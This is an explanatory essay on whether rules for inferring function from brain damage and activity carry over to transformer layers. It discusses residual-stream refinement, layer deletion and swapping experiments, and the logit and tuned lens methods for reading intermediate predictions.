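# Transformer layers refine a shared representation and cortical areas are separate parts: what this means for inferences borrowed from neuroscience

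## Layers, cortical areas and the argument that they differ

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most such models are transformers, which consist of a sequence of many processing stages, called layers, that share the same design. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and neuroscientists divide it into areas that differ in structure, connections and function. Much of what they know about each area's function comes from the effects of brain damage and from recordings of brain activity. Since the nineteenth century, they have developed rules for inferring a part's function from such evidence.

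Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, and many have borrowed the rules. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explicitly recommend the neuroscientist's toolkit, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find both fields stuck at the same gaps between observation and mechanism. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) even borrows anatomical names, calling layers 1 and 2 of a model its "brainstem", layers 8 to 11 its "cortical core" and a few late layers its "motor cortex". *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) states a similar inference explicitly: if disturbing a component of a model produces the errors that follow damage to a certain brain region, that is evidence that the two perform related computations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*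 (2026) is more careful, applying a clinical test of language loss to damaged models but warning against equating a model's components with brain areas.

Whether the rules still work when the part in question is a layer depends on what a layer is.

### How a transformer layer works

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. An embedding may have a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

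Write h_l for the residual stream as it arrives at layer l, so that h_0 is the embedding. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, break the work of one layer into four steps:

1. The attention sublayer takes a normalized copy of the stream and computes an output from it: a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_l)).
2. The model adds that output to the stream: g_l = h_l + a_l.
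3. The feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP, takes a normalized copy of the new state and computes its own output: m_l = FeedForward_l(Norm(g_l)).
4. The model adds this too, and the result goes on to the next layer: h_(l+1) = g_l + m_l.

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it, while the stream itself keeps its scale. Only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token separately.

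The four steps collapse into one equation:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here F_l(h_l) is layer l's update, a_l + m_l, which is everything the layer adds to the stream. The state h_(l+1) is the whole stream after that addition. For example, if the stream held only three numbers and arrived as (2, 0, 1), an update of (0, −1, 0.5) would change it to (2, −1, 1.5). The next layer receives only this sum, with no marker of which part the previous layer contributed.

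Applying the equation L times, once for each layer in the model, gives the final state:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

At every point, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. These updates aren't quite independent, because each layer computes its update from the state that earlier layers produced. Changing F_3 changes the input to layer 4 and to every layer after it.

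For the final readout into words, the model normalizes h_L and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

In this scheme, the signal does not have to go through any particular layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and a readout. This model can still predict the next token, but only from the current one, so at best it learns which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for example). Every full-sized transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to readout, and its layers add their updates along the way.

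Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding a vector back. A layer's output is therefore available to every later layer and stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. Because the stream has many dimensions, a layer can also pass information to only certain later layers, by writing in directions that only they read. But the stream's capacity is limited, since dozens of layers share it and a single feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

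The argument below is about the standard transformer, which has a single residual stream. *mHC* (2025) notes that the residual connection has kept its original form for a decade, while the functions inside it have changed a good deal. Some recent designs alter the connection itself by carrying several parallel streams, usually four at most. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and distributes its output among them, and in most versions the streams also mix with one another between layers. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models have adopted a simplified version in which the streams do not mix. The single-stream equation doesn't describe those models exactly, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

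### What makes a patch of cortex an area

Van Essen and Glasser (2018), in *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, define a cortical area as a region that differs reliably from its neighbours in at least one of four ways: its cell structure (the kinds, density and arrangement of cells and fibres), its connections, its internal map of the body or the outside world, or its function. Their map of the human cortex has 180 areas in each hemisphere.

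The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the textbook case and meets all four criteria. In monkeys, where anatomists have studied it most closely, stained tissue shows a distinctive band of insulated nerve fibres and a border that Van Essen and Glasser call razor sharp. V1 receives its main input from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes, and it connects with 25 other cortical areas. It contains an orderly map of one half of the visual field, so neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring patches of tissue. Many of its neurons respond selectively to edge orientation, direction of motion, colour or depth.

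V1 is unusually easy to define as a distinct area. *Retinotopic organization of extrastriate cortex in the owl monkey* remarks that the usual criteria for defining an area already need exceptions for the next visual areas. Still, in *Principles of cortical areas and their implications for neuroimaging*, Petersen, Seitzman and colleagues (2024) call the division of the cortex into discrete areas a fundamental concept of cortical organization.

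The same four criteria can be applied to transformer layers. (These are unrelated to the six layers of cells, called laminae, that are stacked through the thickness of most of the cortex.) In structure, the layers of a standard transformer are copies of one design and differ only in their learned weights. In connections, they all read from and add to the same residual stream. They have no internal map in the anatomist's sense because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Only experiments can settle whether the layers differ in function.

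Layers have clearer boundaries than cortical areas, because the engineers who built the model defined exactly where each layer begins and ends. But a clear boundary is easy to create, and the rules borrowed from neuroscience require more than that.

### The rules at issue

The six region-based inference standards discussed below are rules for inferring what a part of a system does from the effects of removing it, its activity or its position.

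- Lesion necessity: if damage to a part impairs a task, the part is necessary for that task.
- Double dissociation: if damage to part A impairs task 1 more than task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse, the two tasks depend on different parts.
- Subtraction: if two tasks differ by one mental process, the difference in activity between them shows where that process happens.
- Functional localizer: the units that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another (faces against objects, say) make up the region for that kind of stimulus.
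- Reverse inference: if a region that usually accompanies some mental process is active, that process is going on.
- Stage from position: how far along the pathway a part lies shows how early or late its processing comes.

Double dissociation is the most prestigious of the six. Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces it to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 whether the temporal lobes are specialised for telling things apart by sight. Patients with temporal damage failed at this but could still tell things apart by touch. Teuber saw that this alone proved little, since brain damage might impair the visual task more easily than the touch task. A second patient, with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern, rules out that explanation. Teuber's definition was stricter than the one in the list because it required unimpaired performance on the spared task. The standard example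 today, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats, pairs Broca's area, where damage impairs speaking, with Wernicke's area, where damage impairs understanding.

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) point out in *Divide and conquer* that researchers can find many distinct regions in any normal person within a few minutes of scanning, but that their locations differ somewhat between people. Experimenters therefore use a functional localizer, a standard contrast, to find the region in each person. They then test that same region on the task of interest, as EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?* explains.

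Reverse inference has the weakest support. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, states that it is not deductively valid but can provide some information. How much it provides depends on how selectively a region responds. If a region becomes active in nearly every task, its activity provides little information about any one of them.

Inferring a cortical area's processing stage from its position relies on anatomy. Forward connections through the cortex link different laminae than backward connections do, and Van Essen and Glasser list the hierarchy of areas based on this difference among the principles of cortical organization.

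### What the rules take for granted

*Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology* (Davies and McGeer, 2007) lists the assumptions behind inferences from damage: the mind consists of fairly independent modules, which damage can impair one at a time; damage to one module does not reorganise the others; and all healthy people share the same arrangement of modules. The last assumption, universality, lets researchers combine evidence from different patients. Claims about a single language model don't require it, because an experimenter can damage the same model repeatedly and restore it perfectly each time. Researchers still need it to generalise from one model to another.

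The rest of the list needs some adapting because it concerns damage, whereas three of the six standards are based on activity and one on position. Four assumptions cover all six standards.

Parts are separate when each has its own inputs, outputs and code, meaning its own way of representing information. V1 is a fair example, with its dedicated input from the eyes and its own map of the visual field. Transformer layers read their inputs from a common channel and write their outputs to it, but whether each layer has its own code is an open question. If layers other than the next one can use a layer's output, the layers share a format and are not separate in that respect.

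Inferences from local activity assume that activity in a part reflects work done in that part. For layers, whether this holds depends on what one measures. If a researcher records the residual stream after layer 20 and finds that it distinguishes nouns from verbs, layer 3 may have written that distinction and layer 20 may have contributed nothing to it. The state after any layer contains everything that earlier layers wrote and no later layer has cancelled. The update of layer 20 is a better candidate for that layer's own activity, though it also depends on the layer's input.

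Clean removal means that taking a part out removes its function and leaves the rest working normally. Either condition can fail without the other. The function may survive because other parts also perform it, or it may be lost and other parts may stop working normally too. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, whom Davies quotes, expressed the second condition in terms of boxes in a diagram of the mind, saying that damage can subtract boxes but cannot add new ones. A language model meets a strict reading of this condition, because its remaining weights stay the same after an experimenter deletes a layer, so no new component can appear. But every later layer now receives a different vector and may respond to it differently. In some cases the response makes up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair.

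The fixed-order assumption is that a part's position in the pathway determines its stage of processing. This is trivially true of a transformer in one sense, because its layers run in a fixed sequence. But the assumption also requires that layer 10, for example, do a job that could not be done at position 9 or 14. The residual stream has the same width throughout, so a layer can be run out of order, and experiments are needed to find out whether the output still makes sense.

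### The argument, premise by premise

The case against treating layers as cortical areas then runs as follows.

1. Each of the six standards supports its conclusion only to the extent that one or more of the four assumptions hold.
2. Transformer layers violate these assumptions, to a degree that experiments can measure.
3. Therefore the standards do not carry over to layers unless someone repairs them.

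The first premise is easiest to check one standard at a time. Inferring from a lesion that a part is necessary for a skill requires clean removal, meaning that the skill was lost because the part is missing and not because its removal disturbed something elsewhere. Double dissociation requires clean removal in both cases, and also separate parts, because it concludes that two tasks depend on different ones. Subtraction, functional localizers and reverse inference all infer where work happens from where activity appears, so they depend on local activity. Subtraction also requires pure insertion, which *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) describes as the assumption that the mental components of a task do not interact, so that an experimenter can add one without changing the others. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), a review of how brain imaging developed, counts attributing extra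 activity to the added process as the field's first misconception. Inferring stage from position requires little more than fixed order.

"Supports" is deliberately weaker than "proves". Davies argues that double dissociation works by inference to the best explanation rather than by deduction: separate modules explain the two patients better than the available alternatives do. McGeer adds that this depends on background assumptions, which make any other account of a double dissociation complicated and so less persuasive. If an assumption fails, the evidence still counts, but the alternatives become more plausible. How much this matters depends on how badly the assumption fails, which is why the second premise is stated in terms of degree. If deleting a layer barely changed the updates of the layers after it, lesion evidence would lose very little force. If it changed them by half, much of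 the observed damage might be due to those later layers.

The second premise does not follow from the residual equation, although writers on the subject sometimes talk as if it did. Layers that share a channel can still have a strict division of labour. Each layer could write to its own directions in the stream, and only particular later layers could read them. In such a model, deleting a layer could remove one function and leave the rest nearly intact, the order of layers could matter a great deal, and most of the rules borrowed from neuroscience would hold fairly well. The equation allows layers to share directions, but how much they do so has to be measured.

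McGeer reports the objection that the study of patients is circular, because behaviour supports a claim about modules only if one already accepts the assumptions, and the same behaviour cannot then justify them. Researchers who study language models have an advantage over neuropsychologists here, because they can check the assumptions directly by recording the stream at every layer, deleting layers one at a time or running them in a different order. Where an assumption fails, they can often measure what it would have guaranteed. For instance, they can record how the remaining layers respond to a deletion instead of assuming that those layers work as before.

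Neuroscientists disagree about how separate cortical areas are. If areas also break the four assumptions, the contrast between areas and layers is smaller. The standards would still need revising for layers, because the conclusion depends only on the two premises, and neither is about the cortex. They would also need revising for the brain.

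## What iterative refinement claims, and what it does not

Iterative refinement is the claim that successive layers make small corrections to one shared representation that already approximates the output. Researchers first proposed it for residual networks, image classifiers that used the equation h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l) before transformers did. In those networks, F_l consists mainly of convolutions (small filters that slide across an image), and the unit that computes it is usually called a block.

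The older view was that each layer computes a new, more abstract representation from the previous one, going from edges to shapes to whole objects. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, call this the representation view and suggest that it goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 work on the cat's visual cortex. Comparisons with the brain were routine. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) put biological vision at about half a dozen layers, at a time when some residual networks already had 1,202. They explain in a footnote that their count rests on "the common assumption" that a layer corresponds to a cortical area.

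### Deleting and shuffling blocks

In what they called a lesion study, Veit and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from VGG, a conventional network with 15 layers and no residual connections. Whichever layer they removed, the network's accuracy at sorting small pictures into ten categories fell to chance. They then did the same to a residual network with 54 blocks. Deleting a block that shrinks the image lowered accuracy modestly, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they shuffled the blocks more.

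Their explanation starts from the equation. With two blocks, the final state is

h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0))

With two residual blocks, a signal can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each extra block doubles the number, so 54 blocks give 2^54 paths. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer of VGG breaks its only path. Deleting ten blocks left 2^44 paths and raised the error only from about 6% to around 20%.

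Most of those paths seem to matter little in training. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they retrained the network with only 23 blocks active at each step, it did as well as before. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a set of separate models whose outputs are averaged, though they added that it isn't strictly one.

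Greff and colleagues noted that this account doesn't explain how a block that belongs to billions of small networks can work when its inputs change depending on which other blocks are present. They proposed that the blocks within one stage of a network all estimate the same features. The first gives a rough estimate and the rest improve it. Deleting a block would then give the next one a rougher version of the representation it usually receives, and it could work much as before.

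To make this testable, they wrote A for the value a feature is converging on and a_k for its value after block k, and required the error a_k − A to average zero over many images. Each block's update must therefore also average zero. They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network and found that the average errors were close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and that the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

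This is a lenient test. A block that added 5 to some feature for every cat and subtracted 5 for every dog would pass it, given equal numbers of each, even though the block had introduced something new. The shrinking spread isn't decisive either, because a series of unrelated random updates would also get closer to its end point as fewer updates remained. Greff and colleagues also kept part of the representation view, since they expected a new level of abstraction each time their network changed the width of its representation between stages. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so by that criterion the whole model would be a single stage, which is a much stronger claim than their experiment supports.

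### Updates that reduce the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, restated refinement in terms of the loss, the number that training reduces. It is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Let L(h) be the loss that a model would incur if it applied its final readout to the state h straight away, without running the remaining blocks. If the next block adds a small update F, then

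L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, if the gradient is (0.5, 0) and the update is (−0.2, 0.3), the loss should fall by 0.1. The update's second entry makes no difference because the gradient's second entry is zero.

Applying the formula at every block gives

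L(h_L) ≈ L(h_0) + F_0 · ∇L(h_0) + … + F_(L−1) · ∇L(h_(L−1))

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point at least partly against the gradient. Each block would then resemble one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, but it would adjust the representation instead of the weights. This predicts a negative cosine between a block's update and the gradient, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means right angles. The formula omits terms that grow with the square of the update, so it is reliable only when updates are small.

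In four kinds of residual network, the cosine was negative at every block, and more so in the later ones. In two of these designs, however, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, the very first by up to twice its original length, and deleting them severely damaged performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks learn new representations while later ones refine them. But the later blocks did not all perform the same step. Making them share one set of weights hurt performance until the researchers gave each repetition its own normalization.

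Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its absolute value never exceeded 0.05, though random vectors of the same dimension would rarely reach 0.001. The alignment is therefore real, but it accounts for at most a twentieth of an update's length, and nearly all of the update is at right angles to the gradient.

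The expansion doesn't show what the rest is for, but some of it could be preparation for later layers. A layer might record which noun is the subject of the sentence without improving the prediction until a later layer uses that information to choose between "is" and "are". The approximation allows for this because training lowers the sum of the terms and doesn't require each term to be negative.

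### Four properties

"Iterative refinement" thus refers to several properties, and a network can have some without the others. These properties also cast doubt on different assumptions behind the region-based standards.

If layers share a format, layers other than the next one can use a layer's output, which could undermine the assumption that layers are separate parts. One can test for a shared format by giving a layer the state from a different depth, or by training a decoder on the states after one layer and applying it to the states after another. Belrose and colleagues found that such decoders usually transfer well to nearby layers, but that representations drift apart with distance. Neighbouring layers may therefore share a format even if the first and last layers do not.

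One can measure the size of a layer's update by comparing its length with the length of the state, or by taking the angle between the states before and after the layer. The smaller the update, the less the state after the layer reflects what that layer added, which undermines inferences from local activity. Even a small update can matter, though, because a change of 3% may decide which of two nearly tied words the model produces.

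A model makes steady progress toward the output if the loss keeps falling when the readout is applied after each successive layer. The gradient test is a local version of the same thing. If each layer responds to whatever error is left, deleting one may not remove only that layer's contribution, because the next layer has more to correct and may correct more. This is called self-repair. But layers that make steady progress can still do different jobs, just as each station on an assembly line brings a car closer to completion even though the station that fits the doors can't paint them.

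Two layers nearly commute if swapping their order hardly changes the model's output, and KL divergence is a natural way to measure the change. If layers nearly commute, that counts against the assumption that their order is fixed, but not against the assumption that they are separate parts. Two layers that use entirely different directions of the stream are as separate as parts can be, and they commute perfectly.

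### Why a swap disturbs less than a deletion

Take two neighbouring layers with updates F and G. In the normal order, the second layer computes its update from a state that the first has already changed, so the result is h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)). When F(h) is small,

G(h + F(h)) ≈ G(h) + G′(h)F(h)

where G′(h) is the matrix that describes how G's output responds to a small change in its input. Leaving out the (h) after each function, the three cases are:

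- F then G: h + F + G + G′F
- G then F: h + F + G + F′G
- G deleted: h + F

Swapping the layers keeps both updates and changes only the interaction between them, from G′F to F′G. Deleting G removes both G and the interaction. If updates and sensitivities are both around a tenth, the interaction is around a hundredth, so swapping the layers changes the output about a tenth as much as deleting G does.

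Replacement puts a copy of one layer in another's position, exchanging G for a second F. Its error is therefore roughly F − G, which is small only if the two layers compute nearly the same update. Garcia (2026) reaches the same ranking in *No Free Swap*, finding that the error from a replacement grows with the size of the update, while the error from a swap grows with that size multiplied by the other layer's sensitivity.

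A stream of two numbers shows this. Layer A adds 0.1 times the second number to the first, and layer B adds 0.1 times the first number to the second. The table gives the results starting from x = (1, 1), first with these layers and then with 1 in place of 0.1. Each error is the straight-line distance from the result of running A and then B.

| | Entries of 0.1 | Entries of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | (1.1, 1.11) | (2, 3) |
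| B then A | (1.11, 1.1) | (3, 2) |
| B deleted | (1.1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Error from the swap | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| Error from the deletion | 0.11 | 2 |

The swap does about an eighth as much damage as the deletion when the entries are small, and 70% as much when they are large.

Yet A and B move information in opposite directions, and neither can replace the other. In the small example, running A twice gives (1.2, 1), an error of 0.15, which is worse than deleting B. Two layers can therefore do different things and still be swapped with little harm.

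Layers can tolerate being swapped without having learned the same transformation. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, found that BERT, an early transformer, tolerates swaps of neighbouring layers, and took this as a sign that its layers learn very similar transformations. But when they filled all twelve positions with copies of a single layer, accuracy fell to chance. Their other comparison, in a small convolutional network, fits the derivation better. Swapping neighbours there also reduced accuracy to chance. Adding residual connections removed almost all of the loss, while adding normalization didn't help. Without residual connections, the two orders give G(F(h)) and F(G(h)), which have no terms in common.

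The interaction terms can be small either because the updates and sensitivities are small, as in the example, or because each layer is largely insensitive to the directions in which the other writes. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the directions that matter most to one block align with those of the next at about chance level. The exception was a group of middle layers in OLMo, an open language model, where alignment peaked at 3.8 times the baseline after training. Swaps in that region might do more harm. Later layers may also amplify a small error.

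### Composition, smooth steps or averaging

Deeper models predict text better, and any account of refinement should explain what the extra layers contribute. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three possibilities. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a higher level of abstraction from the one below, as in the old representation view. In procedural assembly, the layers are steps along a smooth path, and adding layers approximates that path more closely. In ensemble averaging, many layers compute noisy versions of the same correction, and their errors partly cancel out.

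Liu and colleagues first measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The layers in between turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. Across models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They took this as evidence against compositional assembly, the idea that a deeper model keeps the early steps of a shallower one and adds new steps after them.

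An update smaller than the state can still turn it substantially. They modeled the typical token in Pythia-410m as turning 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees, per middle layer. An update at right angles to the state must be almost half as long as the state to turn it that far. A real layer with updates of this size therefore falls somewhere between the two columns of the table.

To choose between the other two accounts, the paper tests whether consecutive updates point the same way, as they should on a smooth path, and finds that they mostly don't. It also fits a formula with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data to the losses of about 200 training runs from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of models of many sizes. The part of the loss due to depth falls as one over depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

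Averaging predicts that the loss falls as 1/n, a power of 1, where n is the number of layers. If each layer contributes an independent error of size 1/n, the errors add up to about √n × 1/n = 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/n. For a smooth path, the predicted power is 3, so the loss falls as 1/n³. Liu and colleagues checked both predictions by training small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The power approached 3 when all the layers of the larger network had the same weights, so that its states followed a smooth path, and stayed close to 1 when each layer had its own random weights.

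The evidence for averaging is good but circumstantial. Networks imitating the smooth path also showed a power near 1 early in training, and stayed there longest when the target predictions were sharply peaked, so the power alone can't distinguish averaging from the smooth path. The angles between consecutive updates can't either, because they were far from zero even on the smooth path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

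Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, gave the ensemble picture a mathematical basis by proving that any residual network with smooth updates expands into a sum of a direct path, terms for single blocks, interactions between pairs of blocks, and so on. The pair terms are the same G′F that appears in the derivation above. A deeper network is a larger ensemble in the sense that adding depth adds terms to this sum. But they call the analogy inexact because the paths share parameters, while the members of a true ensemble are separate models. The theorem also holds whatever the blocks have learned, so it does not establish whether the terms are repeated attempts at one job or different jobs. Only repeated attempts at one job would be averaging in Liu and colleagues' sense.

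One of Dherin and Munn's experiments suggests that the interactions between blocks improve accuracy. They trained image classifiers without normalization and multiplied every update by a constant to keep the sums from exploding. A constant of 1/n turns the sum over single blocks into an average. The larger constant 1/√n gives more weight to interactions, and it gave higher accuracy, 89.0% against 87.5% with 100 layers and 86.8% against 81.5% with 1,000. They suggest that 1/n may suppress the interactions too strongly. They haven't yet tried this on transformers.

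Averaging could also coexist with a division of labour. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups, each with its own job. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct completion is "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model failed, and then restored one clean state at a time. Restoring a state at the name's tokens worked in an earlier range of layers than restoring one at "downtown". The example covers only one prompt in one model. Restoring a state also brings back everything that earlier layers had written into it, so the experiment shows where the information is more directly than it shows which layers produced it. If such groups exist, a whole group would be a better counterpart to a cortical area than a single layer, and deleting one layer could easily fail to reveal what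 its group does.

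## Reading the model's prediction at intermediate layers

The residual stream has the same width at every depth, so the readout that turns the final state into a prediction can also take any earlier state as its input. A lens is a method that reads a prediction from an intermediate state. If layers refine a single prediction, a lens should show a rough version of it in early layers and better versions in later ones.

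### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The method is to run the model on a text, record h_l, the state of the stream at some depth l, and put it through the model's final readout as if it were the final state. With W for the readout matrix, and leaving out the softmax, this is

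LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W

The model's final scores are Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))) W. The logit lens sets every remaining layer's update to zero, which leaves Norm(h_l) W, and it needs no training.

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor" and the later one "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The first few layers often gave nonsense. By the middle, the word that the model would finally choose usually ranked high, and after one large jump at the first layer the KL divergence from the final output fell fairly smoothly. There were exceptions. When a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma"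 correctly, but the word ranked low until the last few layers.

The lens wouldn't necessarily work, because a network could compute the same function while each layer stored its information in different directions. The lens would then produce nonsense until the end. nostalgebraist's explanation for why it works was that residual connections make it easy to leave the format of the stream unchanged, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. If the lens gives sensible words at some depth, the state there shares at least part of its format with the final state. A failure is harder to interpret, because the prediction may be missing or may be in another format.

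### The tuned lens

The logit lens failed on several later models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the current token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average output probabilities of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

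Belrose and colleagues traced the logit lens's errors to two causes. To illustrate the first, suppose the stream holds only two numbers, the scores for "cat" and "dog", and there is no normalization. If the state after layer 10 is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "cat". But if the later layers add (0, 3) whatever the input, the output will be "dog", and the lens is wrong because it leaves out that constant. The second cause, which they call representational drift, would occur if layer 10 stored the two scores in the opposite order and a later layer switched them back.

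The tuned lens, which they introduced in 2023, corrects for both:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own translator, consisting of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l. The matrix converts the representation at layer l into the format that the readout uses, and the vector stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjusts the translator to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't reward the translator for learning facts that are missing from the model.

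On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, with much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

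In the same paper, Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely changed the loss. To their knowledge, they were the first to repeat Veit and colleagues' lesion study on a transformer. They took the result as evidence that neighbouring layers encode similar representations.

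The success of the tuned lens is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks. The lens needs a separate linear map A_l at each layer, which counts against a single format shared by all layers, because with one format the constant b_l could correct the bias on its own. It is also weak evidence that a linear map can convert between the formats. Belrose and colleagues point out that such a map can also join the bottom half of one network to the top half of another that was trained separately, and those two never shared a stream. Translators usually transfer to nearby layers, which is better evidence, but only that neighbouring layers have similar formats.

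The steady improvement of the tuned lens with depth doesn't distinguish refinement from the alternatives either. Suppose a network worked in strict stages, first finding the subject of a sentence, then its number, then the right verb. Each stage would make the verb easier to extract, so a decoder trained separately at each layer would still improve with depth. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the older logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close the stream already was to a state from which the model could read the answer, not what it would become after more processing.

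### Early guesses

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of those early guesses, and almost all of the early guesses that were rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine".

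The lens itself could be part of the reason that common words appear as early guesses. A decoder trained to match the final output will fall back on word frequencies whenever the state contains little useful information. Gupta and colleagues showed that the average probability the lens gives to each word matches the model's, but a lens that ignored the state completely could pass that test by using b_l alone. In a better check, they retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early guess. With the logit lens, however, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early states. They are probably right, but this means the early guesses are visible only through a trained decoder.

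How early a word appears depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Some of this gap is automatic, because a word that is the default prediction will appear early whenever it is correct. The pattern in answers to factual questions is harder to explain this way. When Pythia correctly produced a three-token answer (like "New York City"), the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A layer can therefore be near the end of one prediction and near the start of another, which makes it hard to infer its stage of processing from its position.

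### Late and abrupt transitions

In newer models, the logit lens reveals little about the final output for much of the depth. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems and found that its predictions started to approach the final output only around the middle, at about the depth where the layers' contributions to the stream shrink. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks. They looked for the layer at which the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output drops below half its maximum. This layer came at 75% to 95% of the depth in 35 of the 36 cases. It came at 7% in the other case, which illustrates why they call the measure somewhat unstable. The overlap between the lens's top five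 tokens and the model's passed 30% only at 86% to 97% of the depth.

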